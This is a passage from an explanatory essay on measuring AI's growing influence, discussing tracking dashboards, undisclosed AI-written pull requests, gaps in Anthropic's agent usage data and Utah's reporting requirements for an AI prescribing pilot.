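The website *Tracking AI Influence* tries to monitor AI's growing influence on the economy, culture and the state. It grew out of concern about gradual disempowerment and combines three headline indicators with recent news. Gathering this evidence in one place is useful, but three indicators can't cover all those areas, and the amount of news about AI partly reflects what journalists find interesting. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicators are more systematic, but they are meant to detect explosive economic growth, which could happen whether people or machines made the important decisions.

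Better dashboards would need better data. The most basic gap is that nobody has a list of decisions, comparable to O\*NET's list of tasks, to use as the denominator when calculating AI's share. Researchers can count pull requests or prescriptions, but they have no agreed way to add them together.

The amount of work AI did is often uncertain, because people don't always say when they used it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined about 238,000 pull requests for code that sets up computer systems. It classified 10,779 as coming from disclosed agents and 27,842 from "silent" ones. AI's share was therefore 4.5% counting only disclosed agents and 16% counting both.

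Company records also miss the cases where people are least involved. Anthropic's figures on planning and execution exclude sessions that run without a user present, which the company says make up a substantial part of Claude Code's activity. Its records also may not show when people are involved, since an agent that appears to act alone may send its work to a person Anthropic can't see. In its study of agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved, but that involvement could range from careful review to a reflexive click.

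Most of the evidence is also about programming, which accounted for nearly half of the agents' actions in that study, while no other field made up more than a few per cent. Regulators could fill some of the gaps in other fields by requiring companies to report. Utah already receives monthly reports on its prescribing pilots, and according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic has provided analyses of cases where its system and the doctors disagreed. A bank or an employer that uses AI to rank applicants could keep the same kind of record.
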